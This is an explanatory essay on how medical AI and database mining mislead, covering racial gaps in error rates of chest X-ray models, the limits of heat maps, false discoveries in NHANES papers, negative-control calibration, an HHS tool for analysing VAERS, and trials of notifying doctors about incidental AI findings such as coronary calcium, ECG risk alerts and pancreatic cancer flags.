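A model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still make different errors in each. Suppose its AUROC is 0.80 in both groups and its scores follow bell curves of equal width, but every score in the second group is half a standard deviation lower. With the same cut-off for both groups, the model might detect 80% of the sick patients in the first group and wrongly flag 36% of the others. In the second group, it would detect 63% and wrongly flag 20%.

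Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found much the same pattern in 117 chest X-ray models. In the Boston and Stanford collections, no model had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups, but the rate of false alarms differed significantly in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. In Boston, the median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At Stanford, it was 6.

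Fewer false alarms usually came with more missed disease. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model wrongly flagged 13% of Hispanic patients' X-rays and 28% of White patients' X-rays. It detected 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients.

Pooling data from the two hospitals with data from others made 40 of the 117 models appear to rank patients less accurately in some racial groups than in others. Because the racial mix of patients varies by hospital, a difference between hospitals can look like a difference between races.

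The researchers suggest checking the cut-off before retraining a model, which is sensible, but their result does not rule out a shortcut. If a model used race to subtract a fixed amount from every Hispanic patient's score, the AUROC for Hispanic patients would stay the same, but the model would miss more of their illnesses, as in the example above. Milder disease could produce the same shift, and the researchers stress that their test does not identify a cause. Age and the direction of the X-ray are unlikely to explain all of the shift, because the gap in false alarms remained significant in 88 models when the researchers compared patients of similar age, at the same hospital, with the same view.

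The gap was also about as large when the researchers replaced the trained encoder with one whose settings were random. The gap therefore does not require an encoder that has learned to recognise race, although the simple classifier trained on top could still use traces of race.

The study also does not prove that the models rank patients equally well across racial groups. The median difference in AUROC between racial groups in Boston was 0.060, but it needed to exceed about 0.082 to be statistically significant, even before correcting for the number of models.

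For insurance, by contrast, false alarm rates differed significantly between groups in 116 models within hospitals, but in only 18 once the researchers compared patients of similar age. Comparing by age leaves smaller groups, which makes differences harder to detect, but age probably explains much of the gap. Researchers who find that X-ray models work worse for Medicaid patients should therefore check the effect of age before concluding that the models secretly use signs of poverty.

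### What would prove that a model uses a trait

The most direct way to prove that a model uses a trait would be to change the trace of that trait in a patient's scan while leaving the signs of disease alone. If the diagnosis then changed more often than after an irrelevant edit of similar size, the model would be using the trait. Xing and colleagues came close to this test with the direction of the X-ray, which staff choose and which affects the image in known ways. The test is harder for race because nobody knows which features of an X-ray reveal it, so an image generator that made a White patient's X-ray look like a Black patient's might also change how ill the patient looked.

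Until someone solves that problem, researchers have to combine indirect tests. They can weaken a model's encoding of the trait and see whether its errors become more equal, as Brown and colleagues did. They can also test it on patients among whom the trait and the disease are unrelated. If it does worse on those patients than an otherwise identical model trained without the link, it probably relied on the link.

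By this standard, models clearly use sex and age when the training data link them strongly to disease. There is some evidence that they use race to diagnose enlarged hearts, but little evidence about how many patients this harms.

Using a trait can also be reasonable. Breast cancer is much rarer in men, so a model that uses sex will be right more often overall. But it may fail to flag a lump in a man that it would have flagged in a woman. To show harm, researchers would need to compare the model's errors in such men with those of a version that ignores sex.

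### Heat maps

Developers often offer doctors a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. The map gives a useful warning when it highlights a chest drain, but it is less informative when it highlights the lung, because it shows which region the model used but not which feature of that region. *Mask of Truth* makes this point about photographs of the eye, where a model for glaucoma could focus on the correct region but use the wrong feature.

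Heat maps are particularly unsuited to signals spread across the whole image, as race is in chest X-rays. They can also make a meaningless association look convincing. For example, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, heat maps of the knee accompanied the network that predicted who avoided refried beans.

Achara and colleagues at first found no conclusive pattern in their heat maps, although they had built the bias into the data. They then ranked brain regions by how brightly each model's maps highlighted them. They subtracted the ranks for an ordinary diagnostic model from the ranks for the biased diagnostic model, and also from the ranks for the model that inferred sex or race. For sex, the two sets of differences correlated at 0.59 to 0.85, which they took as a sign of shortcuts.

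But subtracting the same numbers from two unrelated lists makes them correlate, with a correlation of about 0.5 if all three vary equally. The researchers ran a further test to account for this, and only three of their six comparisons remained significant.

Heat maps are more useful for suggesting what to test. Jabbour and colleagues noticed that their network for predicting insurance type highlighted bones and joints, which suggested that it was estimating age. They could check this because they had the ages of thousands of patients. A doctor looking at one patient's heat map cannot check, because a bright patch over the heart looks the same whether the model has detected an enlarged heart or the patient's age.

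## Audits of clinical associations found by searching health databases

A misleading association in a diagnostic model affects patients whose hospital uses the model, while one that researchers publish as a medical finding can affect any patient whose doctor reads about it. Large health databases let researchers test thousands of possible associations at very little expense, and many of those that pass the usual statistical test will be false.

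### Why searching produces false findings

In most medical studies, an association counts as statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no association. A test therefore has a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result when no association exists.

Suppose a team tests 1,000 possible links between foods, drugs or blood markers and diseases, and 50 of them are real. The study has 80% power, meaning it detects 80% of real links.

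| | Significant | Not significant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real link | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No link | about 48 | about 902 | 950 |
| Total | about 88 | about 912 | 1,000 |

About 54% of the team's discoveries are wrong. The calculation is the same as for flags for a rare trait, most of which are wrong, except that statistical power replaces sensitivity. If specialists had proposed each of the 1,000 links for a good reason and half were real, about 6% of the discoveries would be wrong.

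AI allows much larger searches. Delphi-2M, for example, covers 1,256 diagnoses, which form almost 1.6 million pairs of an earlier and a later disease. Testing every pair at the 5% threshold would produce about 79,000 significant results even if no disease affected any other.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, a link would need a p-value below 0.005%, and the chance of any false discovery would be at most 5%. But the team would detect only about 5 of the 50 real links instead of 40. Many researchers prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of discoveries that are wrong. This lets them detect more of the real links.

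### Confounding in large samples

Correcting for multiple tests protects against chance but not against confounding, which occurs when something else influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Suppose a drug has no effect on falls, but doctors prescribe it to frailer patients, so 11% of those who take it fall each year, compared with 10% of other patients. A study with 1,000 patients in each group would find a significant difference about 11% of the time. With 100,000 patients in each group, it would almost always find one. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the difference between the groups, but that difference is still due to frailty rather than the drug.

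*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, by Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), gives the example of three papers based on the same American survey, which reported that people with less vitamin D in their blood were more likely to be depressed. Diaz-Amaya and colleagues analyzed data from that survey more thoroughly and found that the link disappeared after they adjusted for diet quality and whether people could reliably get enough food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations in total, and the more thorough one had 2.

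The rule that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia also described a real pattern, so no correction for multiple testing would have removed it.

### The NHANES audit

The survey in the vitamin D example was the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), in which the US government interviews, examines and takes samples from about 10,000 people every two years. The latest release has more than 700 variables, and anyone can download them.

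In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that used NHANES to link one predictor to one health condition. They found 341, published in 147 journals. An average of 4 a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

Most of these papers tested one predictor of a condition with many causes, such as depression or heart disease, and usually adjusted for a few factors such as age, sex, smoking and education. This design can't show how predictors interact, or whether a marker of general inflammation has any specific link to the disease. It also hides how many tests researchers have run. A team that tested 28 predictors of depression in one paper would have to correct for 28 tests, but 28 teams that each tested one predictor would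 not.

Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers, none of which corrected for false discoveries. When Suchak and colleagues did so, treating the papers as one set of 28 tests, only 13 links remained significant.

The split between the 13 links that stayed significant and the 15 that did not depends on the correction method and the number of tests counted, so it does not show which links are true. The audit used the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which is strict because it allows for any kind of dependence between tests. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg method would have left all 28 significant, since every p-value was below 5%. Neither method can account for unpublished tests that found nothing. If researchers had tested 280 predictors and published only these 28, a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for all 280 would also have left 13.

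Two of the papers tested physical activity as a predictor, and after correction the link was significant in only one of them. A link that loses significance may still be real. Confounding can also produce links that remain significant after correction. For example, the link between bad teeth and depression easily remained significant, but poverty could contribute to both.

### Choosing the years

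Suchak and colleagues also checked which years of survey data researchers used. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, calculated from blood cell counts, 10 used only some of the available years. Two of those 10 linked the index to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had suitable data from 1999 to 2020.

Every choice of survey years gives a researcher another chance to get a significant result. NHANES ran ten two-year surveys between 1999 and 2018, so a researcher could choose among 55 unbroken periods. Analysing men, women and everyone separately would give 165 versions of one hypothesis. These versions overlap, so they are not independent tests, but a researcher who reported only the most significant result would get a false positive far more than 5% of the time.

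Some teams may have had a legitimate reason for the years they selected. Half of the 14 papers used data ending in 2018, and the pandemic interrupted the next survey, which makes its data awkward to combine with earlier years. That doesn't explain why a paper on obesity used data starting in 2011 when it could have started in 1999. The audit shows that the teams did not justify their choices, but it cannot show that any particular team tried several periods and picked the best.

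The audit also can't show what share of NHANES research is poor, because its search was designed to find formulaic papers. The search required words such as "association" and "cross-sectional" in the title, so it would have missed similar papers with more original titles.

### What AI contributed

Nobody has shown how many of these papers AI helped to produce. Suchak and colleagues suspect that paper mills, which sell authorship of mass-produced papers, use AI to search the data and write the text. They suspect this because the number of papers grew quickly, the papers are similar, and free software can load NHANES data directly into analysis programs.

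Chatbots can't have started the growth in papers, although they may have sped it up. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and the number of papers that year was already eight times the earlier average. Incentives may also matter. The main author worked in China for 292 of the 316 papers published since 2021, and Suchak and colleagues note that pressures to publish may be different there.

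Maupin and colleagues used language models to rewrite published NHANES papers as three "new" manuscripts with altered numbers. Each took about two hours, including manual corrections. A leading plagiarism detector found overall similarity of 14% to 26%, with no single source above 5%, the level that usually raises concern. The team didn't test whether the manuscripts would get past an editor or a peer reviewer.

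The audit also found 411 papers that repeated another paper's combination of predictor, outcome and population. There were 12 such papers in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers published within one year linked the same dietary and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease. All six used the same survey and could share its errors, but a reader may mistake them for independent confirmations.

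A follow-up study found similar growth well beyond NHANES. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, examined publications based on 36 health datasets and found unusually fast growth in papers using nine of them. These nine datasets accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than expected from the trend up to 2022. They include UK Biobank and MIMIC, the Boston hospital records used in several of the experiments described earlier. The number of papers using the US drug regulator's database of suspected side effects increased 5.6-fold in three years.

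The 11,577 extra papers are not all bad. UK Biobank, for example, released new data during this period, which gave researchers good reasons to publish more. Spick and colleagues counted papers and analysed their titles but did not check their results, and they accept that they can't distinguish paper mills from individuals working alone with language models.

The evidence of copied methods is more direct for one of the nine datasets, CDC WONDER, which consists largely of American death statistics. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, in *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns*, read 40 randomly chosen papers that used it. All 40 used the same statistical method and software and had nearly identical limitations sections, despite having completely different authors. Many such papers describe trends in deaths from well-known diseases, so they are more likely to be uninformative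 than false.

### Negative controls

Researchers can measure confounding by applying their method to a question whose answer they know. A negative control is a pair, such as a drug and a medical problem, in which neither causes the other. *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* uses ingrown nails as a negative control for depression treatments. Ingrown nails may still be associated with some antidepressants, because doctors prescribe those drugs mainly to older people, who have more ingrown nails. If a study's method adjusts for age properly, the association should disappear.

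Schuemie and colleagues developed a way to correct p-values with many such controls, which *A curated and standardized adverse drug event resource* describes. Researchers run the same analysis on each control and record its rate ratio, which is how many times as often the outcome occurs with the drug as without it. Without error, the ratios would all be 1. Their actual average and spread show how far the method tends to go wrong. Researchers can then compare a new result with this spread instead of with an ideal study:

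z = (ln R − μ) ÷ √(σ² + s²)

Here R is the new rate ratio, s is the standard error of its logarithm, μ is the average of the controls' errors on the logarithmic scale, and σ is the spread of those errors after allowing for chance. A result is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Suppose a drug appears to raise the rate of strokes by 50%, a rate ratio of 1.5, and the standard error of the log rate ratio is 0.15. The usual test ignores systematic error, so it gives a z of 2.7 and a p-value of 0.7%. If the controls show that systematic error on the log scale has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, z falls to 1.2 and the p-value rises to 22%. Even with unlimited patients, z would reach only about 1.5, because more data reduces the standard error but not the standard deviation of the systematic error.

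Controls can reveal large errors. *Empirical-Null Calibration Challenges Comparative CNS Safety Signals for Androgen-Receptor Pathway Inhibitors* used reports to the American drug regulator to test four prostate cancer drugs against 18 medical events that they should not affect. Before calibration, 41 of the 72 drug-event pairs were statistically significant, although chance alone would produce only about 4.

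In 34 of those 41 pairs, the drug appeared to protect people from the event. This may be because the analysis compared shares of reports. If most reports about a drug concern a few well-known side effects, every other event makes up a smaller share. An uncorrected analysis of these drugs could therefore miss a real danger as well as raise false alarms.

Calibration works only if the same errors affect the controls and the association being studied. A doctor's choice of antidepressant may depend on how severe the patient's depression is, and severity affects the risk of suicide but not of ingrown nails. Controls like ingrown nails would then make a study of antidepressants and suicide look more reliable than it is. Researchers also have to assume that the drug and outcome in each control are unrelated, usually because nobody has found evidence of a link. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection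 following exposure to fluoroquinolones*, a study of antibiotics and a dangerous weakness of the body's main artery, used 38 drugs as controls, including vitamin C and a hay fever medicine. With 38 controls, one wrong choice has little effect on the calibration.

### A language model for vaccine reports

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is developing an AI tool to analyse the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a national database of health problems that occurred after vaccination. Official descriptions of its purpose have changed. *LLM-Assisted VAERS Analyses*, an entry in the department's list of AI projects for 2024, describes a language model that would help reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) search the database and produce customised results. The FDA began developing the model in December 2023. The entry doesn't mention generating hypotheses.

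HHS posted the list for 2025 around the end of January 2026. Wired's *Health Department Will Mine Unverified Vaccine Injury Claims With New AI Tool* (2026) reports that the list includes a generative AI tool that would find patterns in VAERS and generate hypotheses about the negative effects of vaccines. HHS had not yet deployed the tool.

The change makes HHS's 2024 risk assessment harder to defend. HHS classified the tool as affecting neither people's rights nor their safety, which is reasonable for a search aid but less so for a system that suggests which vaccines may be harmful.

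VAERS is useful for noticing possible vaccine problems but unsuitable for proving them. Anyone can submit a report, nobody has to verify it, and the database doesn't record how many people received each vaccine. If 10 million people receive a vaccine and one person in 1,000 has a heart attack each year, about 190 of them will have one in the following week by coincidence. An AI tool could find a pattern in truthful reports of those heart attacks, but VAERS has no unvaccinated group for comparison, so it can't show that the number is normal.

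A language model could still help by grouping reports that describe the same symptom in different words, some of which a keyword search would miss. Jesse Goodman, a professor of medicine at Georgetown University, told Wired that such models might detect unknown safety problems, but he also expected many false alerts that skilled people would have to investigate. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs VAERS with the FDA, has lost many of the staff who might investigate them.

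Language models can also write a convincing biological explanation for a link that does not exist. For example, the explanations GPT-6 Astra found for the signals in tissue slides were plausible but untested. A reviewer who sees a pattern alongside a mechanism may think that two pieces of evidence agree, when the model wrote the mechanism to fit the pattern.

People can also treat raw reports as proof without AI. Wired describes a memo in which Vinay Prasad, then in charge of vaccines at the FDA, reportedly blamed COVID-19 vaccines for the deaths of at least 10 children without citing evidence. The deaths had been reported to VAERS, and FDA staff had already reviewed those reports.

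The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, has since expanded the search for vaccine injuries. In October, HHS announced an updated monitoring system and reimbursements for doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Reimbursement could bring in real cases that busy doctors would not otherwise report. It would also increase the number of reports even if vaccines caused no more harm than before, so a tool that compared reports from before and after the change could mistake the increase for a rise in vaccine injuries.

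Seitz and Tahir (2026) report in *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans' Medical Records* that Kennedy also wants access to millions of Americans' medical records to look for clues about autism and vaccine injuries. Medical records improve on VAERS in one important way because they can include both vaccinated and unvaccinated people. But vaccinated children may see doctors more often, which gives doctors more chances to diagnose autism. Researchers would have to separate that effect from any effect of the vaccine.

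### Checking a new claim

Several checks can test whether an association is real, and each deals with different errors.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Choosing the hypothesis, years or subgroup after seeing the results | Confounding |
| Negative controls | Errors that also affect unrelated pairs | Errors specific to the link in question |
| Replication in other data | Chance findings and quirks of one database | Confounding that occurs in both |
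| Emulation of a target trial | Unfair comparisons between treated and untreated people | Confounders that nobody recorded |
| Randomised trial | Confounding, recorded or not | Rare harms and effects that take decades |

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and analysis plan before looking at the data. With public data such as NHANES, a researcher can look first and register the plan afterwards without anyone knowing. Spick and colleagues therefore recommend combining preregistration with controlled access, so that researchers have to say what they will test before they get the data. This is not foolproof. UK Biobank already requires an application but is still one of the nine datasets with unusual growth, partly because researchers can freely download summaries of its genetic results.

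Some journals have introduced stricter rules. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that two major publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, no longer consider studies based only on NHANES. This will stop many weak papers and probably some good ones. Other journals ask researchers to justify their use of open data, but *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* points out that AI can write these justifications too.

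Replication protects well against chance findings. If the team in the earlier example retested its 88 discoveries in a separate database with the same power and threshold, about 32 real links and 2 false ones would pass, and about 8 real links would be lost. About 93% of the remaining discoveries would then be correct. Replication protects less against confounding. For example, people who struggle to afford food may have both less vitamin D and more depression, which could produce the same link in any American database.

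To emulate a target trial, researchers describe the randomised trial they would ideally run and then imitate it with existing records. They specify who could join, which treatments they would compare and when they would start counting outcomes. This prevents mistakes such as comparing people who took a drug for at least a year with people who never took it. Everyone in the drug group must have survived that year, so even a useless drug will appear to prolong life. An emulation avoids this by counting outcomes in both groups from the time people are eligible and either start treatment or don't. The comparison may still be unfair if doctors chose the treatment for reasons they didn't record.

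In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment at random, so frailty, income and everything else that could affect the outcome should be similar in both groups. A good trial can therefore overturn a result from health records. However, researchers can't assign people to poverty or smoking, and a trial large enough to show that a treatment works may be far too small to detect a rare harm. If a vaccine seriously harmed 1 person in 100,000, a trial that gave it to 20,000 people would have an 82% chance of including no cases.

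### Two vaccine risks that proved real

VAERS reports have led to the discovery of rare harms that vaccines caused. Wired's examples are a rare clotting disorder in some people who received Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine and myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after mRNA vaccines, particularly in younger males.

The reports alone could not establish either risk. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Adverse Events Reporting System* explains, the CDC and FDA can collect more details about reported cases and then investigate with other systems. One of these, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, uses medical records that show who was vaccinated and when, so researchers can compare the rate of myocarditis in the days just after vaccination with the rate some weeks later. Among young people, the rate was clearly higher just after an mRNA vaccination, and neither coincidence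 nor a greater willingness to report could easily explain the difference.

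## Trials of acting on findings that nobody was looking for

An accurate finding can still leave a patient worse off, for example if it leads to an operation she did not need. To learn whether a finding helps, researchers have to give it to some doctors or patients, withhold it from others, and compare the two groups' outcomes. They have done this for only a few of the things AI can infer from a patient's record.

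An incidental finding is a result about a patient's health that the test was not ordered to find. Radiologists have always made such findings, but AI can look for them in every scan. Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026) describes Percival, a model that can run in the background and detect signs of disease unrelated to the reason for the scan.

### Calcium in the heart's arteries

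Calcium in the coronary arteries, which supply the heart, is a sign of the deposits that can cause a heart attack. It is visible on ordinary chest CTs, and Americans have about 19 million of these scans a year, according to *Top Things to Know* (Wong, 2025), a summary of an American Heart Association statement. Doctors often do nothing about the calcium, although many patients who have it could take statins, which lower cholesterol.

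In the NOTIFY-1 trial, Sandhu, Rodriguez and colleagues (*Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium*, 2022) used an algorithm to look for coronary artery calcium on old chest CTs from 2,113 Stanford patients with no known coronary disease and no statin prescription. The algorithm detected calcium in 424 patients, many of whom the researchers excluded after reading their charts. A radiologist then checked the scans of 194 patients and confirmed calcium in 173. The researchers randomly assigned those 173 to usual care or to notification, in which the patient and her doctor received an image of the calcium and the official advice on statins.

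AI INFORM, a later trial whose first results Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, notified only the doctors.

| Notification compared with usual care | NOTIFY-1 | AI INFORM |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 86 and 87 | 325 and 335 |
| New or stronger cholesterol treatment within 6 months | 51% and 7% (statins only) | 43% and 10% |
| Further heart tests | 15% and 2% (6 months) | 17% and 17% (12 months, non-invasive scans) |

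The notifications clearly changed treatment. At NOTIFY-1's rates, notifying 100 patients would lead to about 44 more statin prescriptions and 13 more patients being tested for coronary disease. Some of those tests may have been worthwhile, but the American Heart Association warns against unnecessary ones. The Boston result suggests that hospitals can avoid the extra testing. Stanford's patients received a picture of their arteries, which may have prompted some to ask for tests.

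In the Boston trial, nine patients in the notification group died within a year, compared with two in the usual-care group. If notification made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 3.5% of the time. Chance is still the most likely explanation, because the researchers compared many outcomes and only five of the 11 deaths were cardiovascular. But the trial provides no evidence that notification saved lives.

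Nobody yet knows whether notification prevents heart attacks. The closest evidence comes from CorCal, a trial of scans that doctors ordered specifically to measure calcium. ESC's *New data presented on the use of coronary artery calcium* (2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 5,772 people to get statin advice based on either a calcium scan or ordinary risk factors such as cholesterol. After about four years, 2.7% of each group had died or had a heart attack, a stroke or a procedure to open an artery. Doctors advised statins more than three times as often in the risk-factor group, but only 23% of patients there kept taking them as advised, compared with 62% in the calcium group. There were too few heart attacks and deaths to show which method was better.

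Official advice already goes beyond this evidence. According to *Age-Dependent Efficacy of Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium on Pre-CAG Chest CT*, the 2026 American guideline recommends statins even for people with mild coronary calcium, and recommends that doctors consider calcium they find by accident.

A much larger trial should show whether that is right. Stanford University's *NOTIFY (New Observations Taking Information From Yesterday)* describes a plan to enrol 40,000 people with substantial calcium on a lung cancer scan and count deaths, heart attacks and strokes. BiotechHunter's entry under the same title gives June 2032 as the completion date. Doctors of patients in the comparison group will receive only a general reminder of the guidelines, so the researchers will know about calcium in thousands of people and not tell them. Withholding this information was easier to defend when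 doctors routinely ignored such calcium than it is now that a guideline recommends acting on it.

### Warnings from an ECG

The best evidence that an unrequested AI result can save lives comes from Taiwan. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a model that uses an ECG to estimate a patient's risk of dying soon. The trial included 15,965 hospital patients and 39 doctors. Doctors in the intervention group received an alert when a patient's score was higher than 95% of scores in an earlier, broader population. About 10% of the hospital patients had scores that high.

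The Educated Patient's *ECG alerts powered by AI could reduce deadly cardiac events* reports that the alert warned doctors of a high risk of death based on the ECG and included a request to attend to the patient intensively. The alert did not name a disease.

Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The rate of death was 17% lower, with an uncertainty range of 1% to 30%. Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs, who also received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group.

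Among those high-risk patients, 0.2% of the intervention group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% of the control group. This difference explains only part of the benefit. If the two groups were about equal in size, the intervention group had roughly 55 fewer deaths, and fewer cardiac deaths among high-risk patients account for only about 17 of those. High scores also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis in the control group, so the alert may have worked as a general warning that a patient was sicker than she looked.

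The researchers randomised patients rather than doctors, so the same doctor could treat people in both groups. The trial's estimate of the benefit is too high if doctors gave flagged patients intensive care beds that patients in the control group needed, and too low if doctors learned from the alerts to read every ECG more carefully.

Hsieh, Lin and colleagues estimated the extra cost at $59,500 per death averted in *Economic analysis of an AI-enabled ECG alert system*, with a range from a small saving to about $386,000. Medication and intensive care cost more for patients in the alert group. Several of the trial's researchers may profit from the model, which their institution has licensed to the computer manufacturer Quanta.

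Other hospitals should repeat the trial before they rely on it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, included no other randomised trial that reported fewer deaths as its main result. Researchers tested ECG alerts for atrial fibrillation in a separate randomised trial. The alerts led to about 40% more diagnoses and made doctors who were not heart specialists more likely to prescribe anti-clotting drugs, but there was no significant difference in strokes or deaths.

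### Call-backs for pancreatic cancer

*AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China* describes the case of Qiu Sijun, a 57-year-old retired bricklayer in eastern China who went for a routine diabetes check-up. Three days later, the head of the hospital's pancreatic department phoned and asked him to come back. He had pancreatic cancer that was still operable.

Pancreatic cancer usually causes no clear symptoms until it is too late to remove the tumour. PANDA, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, looks for it on CTs taken without contrast dye. Radiologists had long thought it impossible to identify the cancer on these scans. The hospital in Ningbo that called Qiu back began using the model in a clinical trial in November 2024. By the time the Oman Observer published *AI is finding deadly tumours that doctors might miss*, the model had analysed more than 180,000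 scans and helped doctors find about two dozen pancreatic cancers, 14 of them early. Many of the patients had come in with bloating or nausea, so doctors already had some reason to look for disease in them.

PANDA flagged about 1,400 patients, and doctors decided that only about 300 of them needed further attention, according to R&D World. About 1 flag in 60 led to a cancer diagnosis.

That is more false alarms than the model's published accuracy would suggest. *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* reports a specificity of 99.9% in 20,530 patients, which would mean about 180 false alarms in 180,000 scans. Much of the gap may arise because the paper counted a flag as correct if the patient had any abnormal growth in the pancreas, even a harmless one, while the Ningbo doctors were deciding who needed more care.

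More recent figures look better but are hard to compare with the earlier ones. The Chinese news report *AI医生的“全科时代”来了* (夏, 2026) gives 84 cancers, 43 of them early, in more than 240,000 scans by August 2026. If both figures count cancers the same way, the hospital found cancer about seven times as often in the last 60,000 scans as in the first 180,000. The increase could be due to higher-risk patients coming to a screening clinic the hospital has since opened, or the later count may include cancers that the earlier one left out.

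The same report describes a clinical trial in Shanghai in which 90% of patients in the screened group survived for a year, compared with 49% in the control group. This difference does not show how much screening extended patients' lives, because survival counts from the date of diagnosis. Suppose a tumour will kill a woman in June 2028 whatever doctors do. If symptoms lead to a diagnosis in January 2028, she survives for five months. If AI finds the tumour in January 2026, she survives for more than two years but dies on the same day. Early surgery probably helps some patients with pancreatic cancer. To measure how much, researchers would have to compare deaths among everyone offered screening with deaths among everyone not offered it, including people who never get cancer.

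### Overdiagnosis and follow-up cascades

Overdiagnosis means finding a real condition that would never have harmed the patient. Unlike a false alarm, it is a correct finding, so a more accurate model does not prevent it and may even increase it. Doctors probably rarely overdiagnose pancreatic cancer because it is so deadly, except in old or very ill people who would soon die of something else. Overdiagnosis is more likely with pancreatic cysts, because most stay harmless.

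In Touch with Science's *AI could help gauge cancer risk after a scan* (2026) describes a model meant to show which cysts need closer follow-up. On past records from 8,707 patients, excluding scans where a radiologist had already described a suspicious mass, the model flagged about 82% of the scans followed within a year by cancer or an advanced precancerous change, and 9% of the others. If 1% of scans were followed by such a diagnosis, about 8% of the flags would be correct. The model could still reduce harm if doctors would otherwise follow up every cyst, but it would increase harm if they would otherwise leave most cysts alone.

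Patients and doctors can rarely recognise overdiagnosis in a single case. A surgeon who removes a cyst will not learn what it would have done if left in place, and the patient may always believe that the operation saved her. Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis only by comparing groups. If they randomly offer screening to half of a population, that half will have more diagnoses at first. The other half should catch up over the years as symptoms appear. If it never does, the remaining difference is a sign of overdiagnosis.

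In a follow-up cascade, one finding leads to a test, the test reveals something else, and doctors investigate that too. Each step can be reasonable even if the patient would have been better off without the first finding. A scan to investigate a harmless cyst might show a spot on the liver, and a biopsy of the spot might cause bleeding.

Models that check for many diseases at once could start far more cascades. 夏 also describes DAMO RADAR, another Alibaba model, which checks an abdominal CT for 146 conditions. If such a model had 99% specificity for each condition and its errors were independent, 77% of people with none of the conditions would get at least one false flag. Real errors tend to cluster in the same patients, so the share would be lower. DAMO RADAR needs scans with contrast dye, and its developers do not consider it suitable for mass screening of people without symptoms.

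### Diabetes risk from a chest X-ray

A false alarm about diabetes is easier to correct, because a blood test can usually show whether the patient has the disease. UIC Today reports that the original X-ray model flagged 1,300 of nearly 10,000 patients who had no diagnosis or record of high blood sugar. Nearly 150 of them fell outside the usual screening guidelines. Doctors should already have been offering the other 1,150 or so a test, so for those patients the model would mainly have served as a reminder.

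The researchers trained that model mostly on White patients from well-off suburbs. Lagari and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus From Chest X-Rays*, tested it on 39,908 patients of a Chicago hospital system. Of these patients, 53% were Black, 23% Latino and 14% White, and most lived in poorer areas. At the time of the X-ray, 26% already had diabetes.

| AUROC in Chicago | Existing diabetes | New diagnosis within 3 years |
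|---|---|---|
| X-ray model alone | 0.792 | 0.695 |
| Age, sex, race, neighbourhood and body-mass index | 0.766 | 0.677 |
| All of these together | 0.808 | 0.703 |

In the original study, the AUROCs were 0.84 for existing diabetes and 0.79 for future diabetes. The association therefore held up fairly well in a very different population for diabetes that patients already had, but much less well for diabetes that developed later. Adding the X-ray to simple facts about the patient also raised the AUROC for future diabetes by only 0.026. This comparison is a little unfair to the X-ray model, because the researchers fitted the simple model to Chicago patients but did not retrain the X-ray model.

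The forecast may be weaker partly because the model detects the effects of diabetes on the body better than the conditions that lead to it. The model relies largely on where fat lies in the chest and upper abdomen, which doctors already connect with diabetes. This association is more believable than one between beer and knees, but the fat pattern may become clear only once the disease is established.

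Another limitation of the 0.792 figure is that it measures how well the model recognises diagnosed diabetes, whereas screening is meant to find undiagnosed cases. Those are often milder, so they may be harder to detect. Even if the model recognised them equally well, and 2% of people without a diagnosis had diabetes, only about 5% of the people it flagged would have the disease, under the bell-curve assumption used earlier. Some "new" diagnoses may also have been old diabetes that nobody had tested for. Lagari and colleagues excluded diagnoses in the first 90 days to reduce this problem, but many patients had no blood test in that period.

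A better study would offer the same blood test to flagged and unflagged patients. It would show how many cases the model finds and how many it misses. A randomised version could also show whether the flagged patients end up healthier.

### Prompts about HIV and suicide

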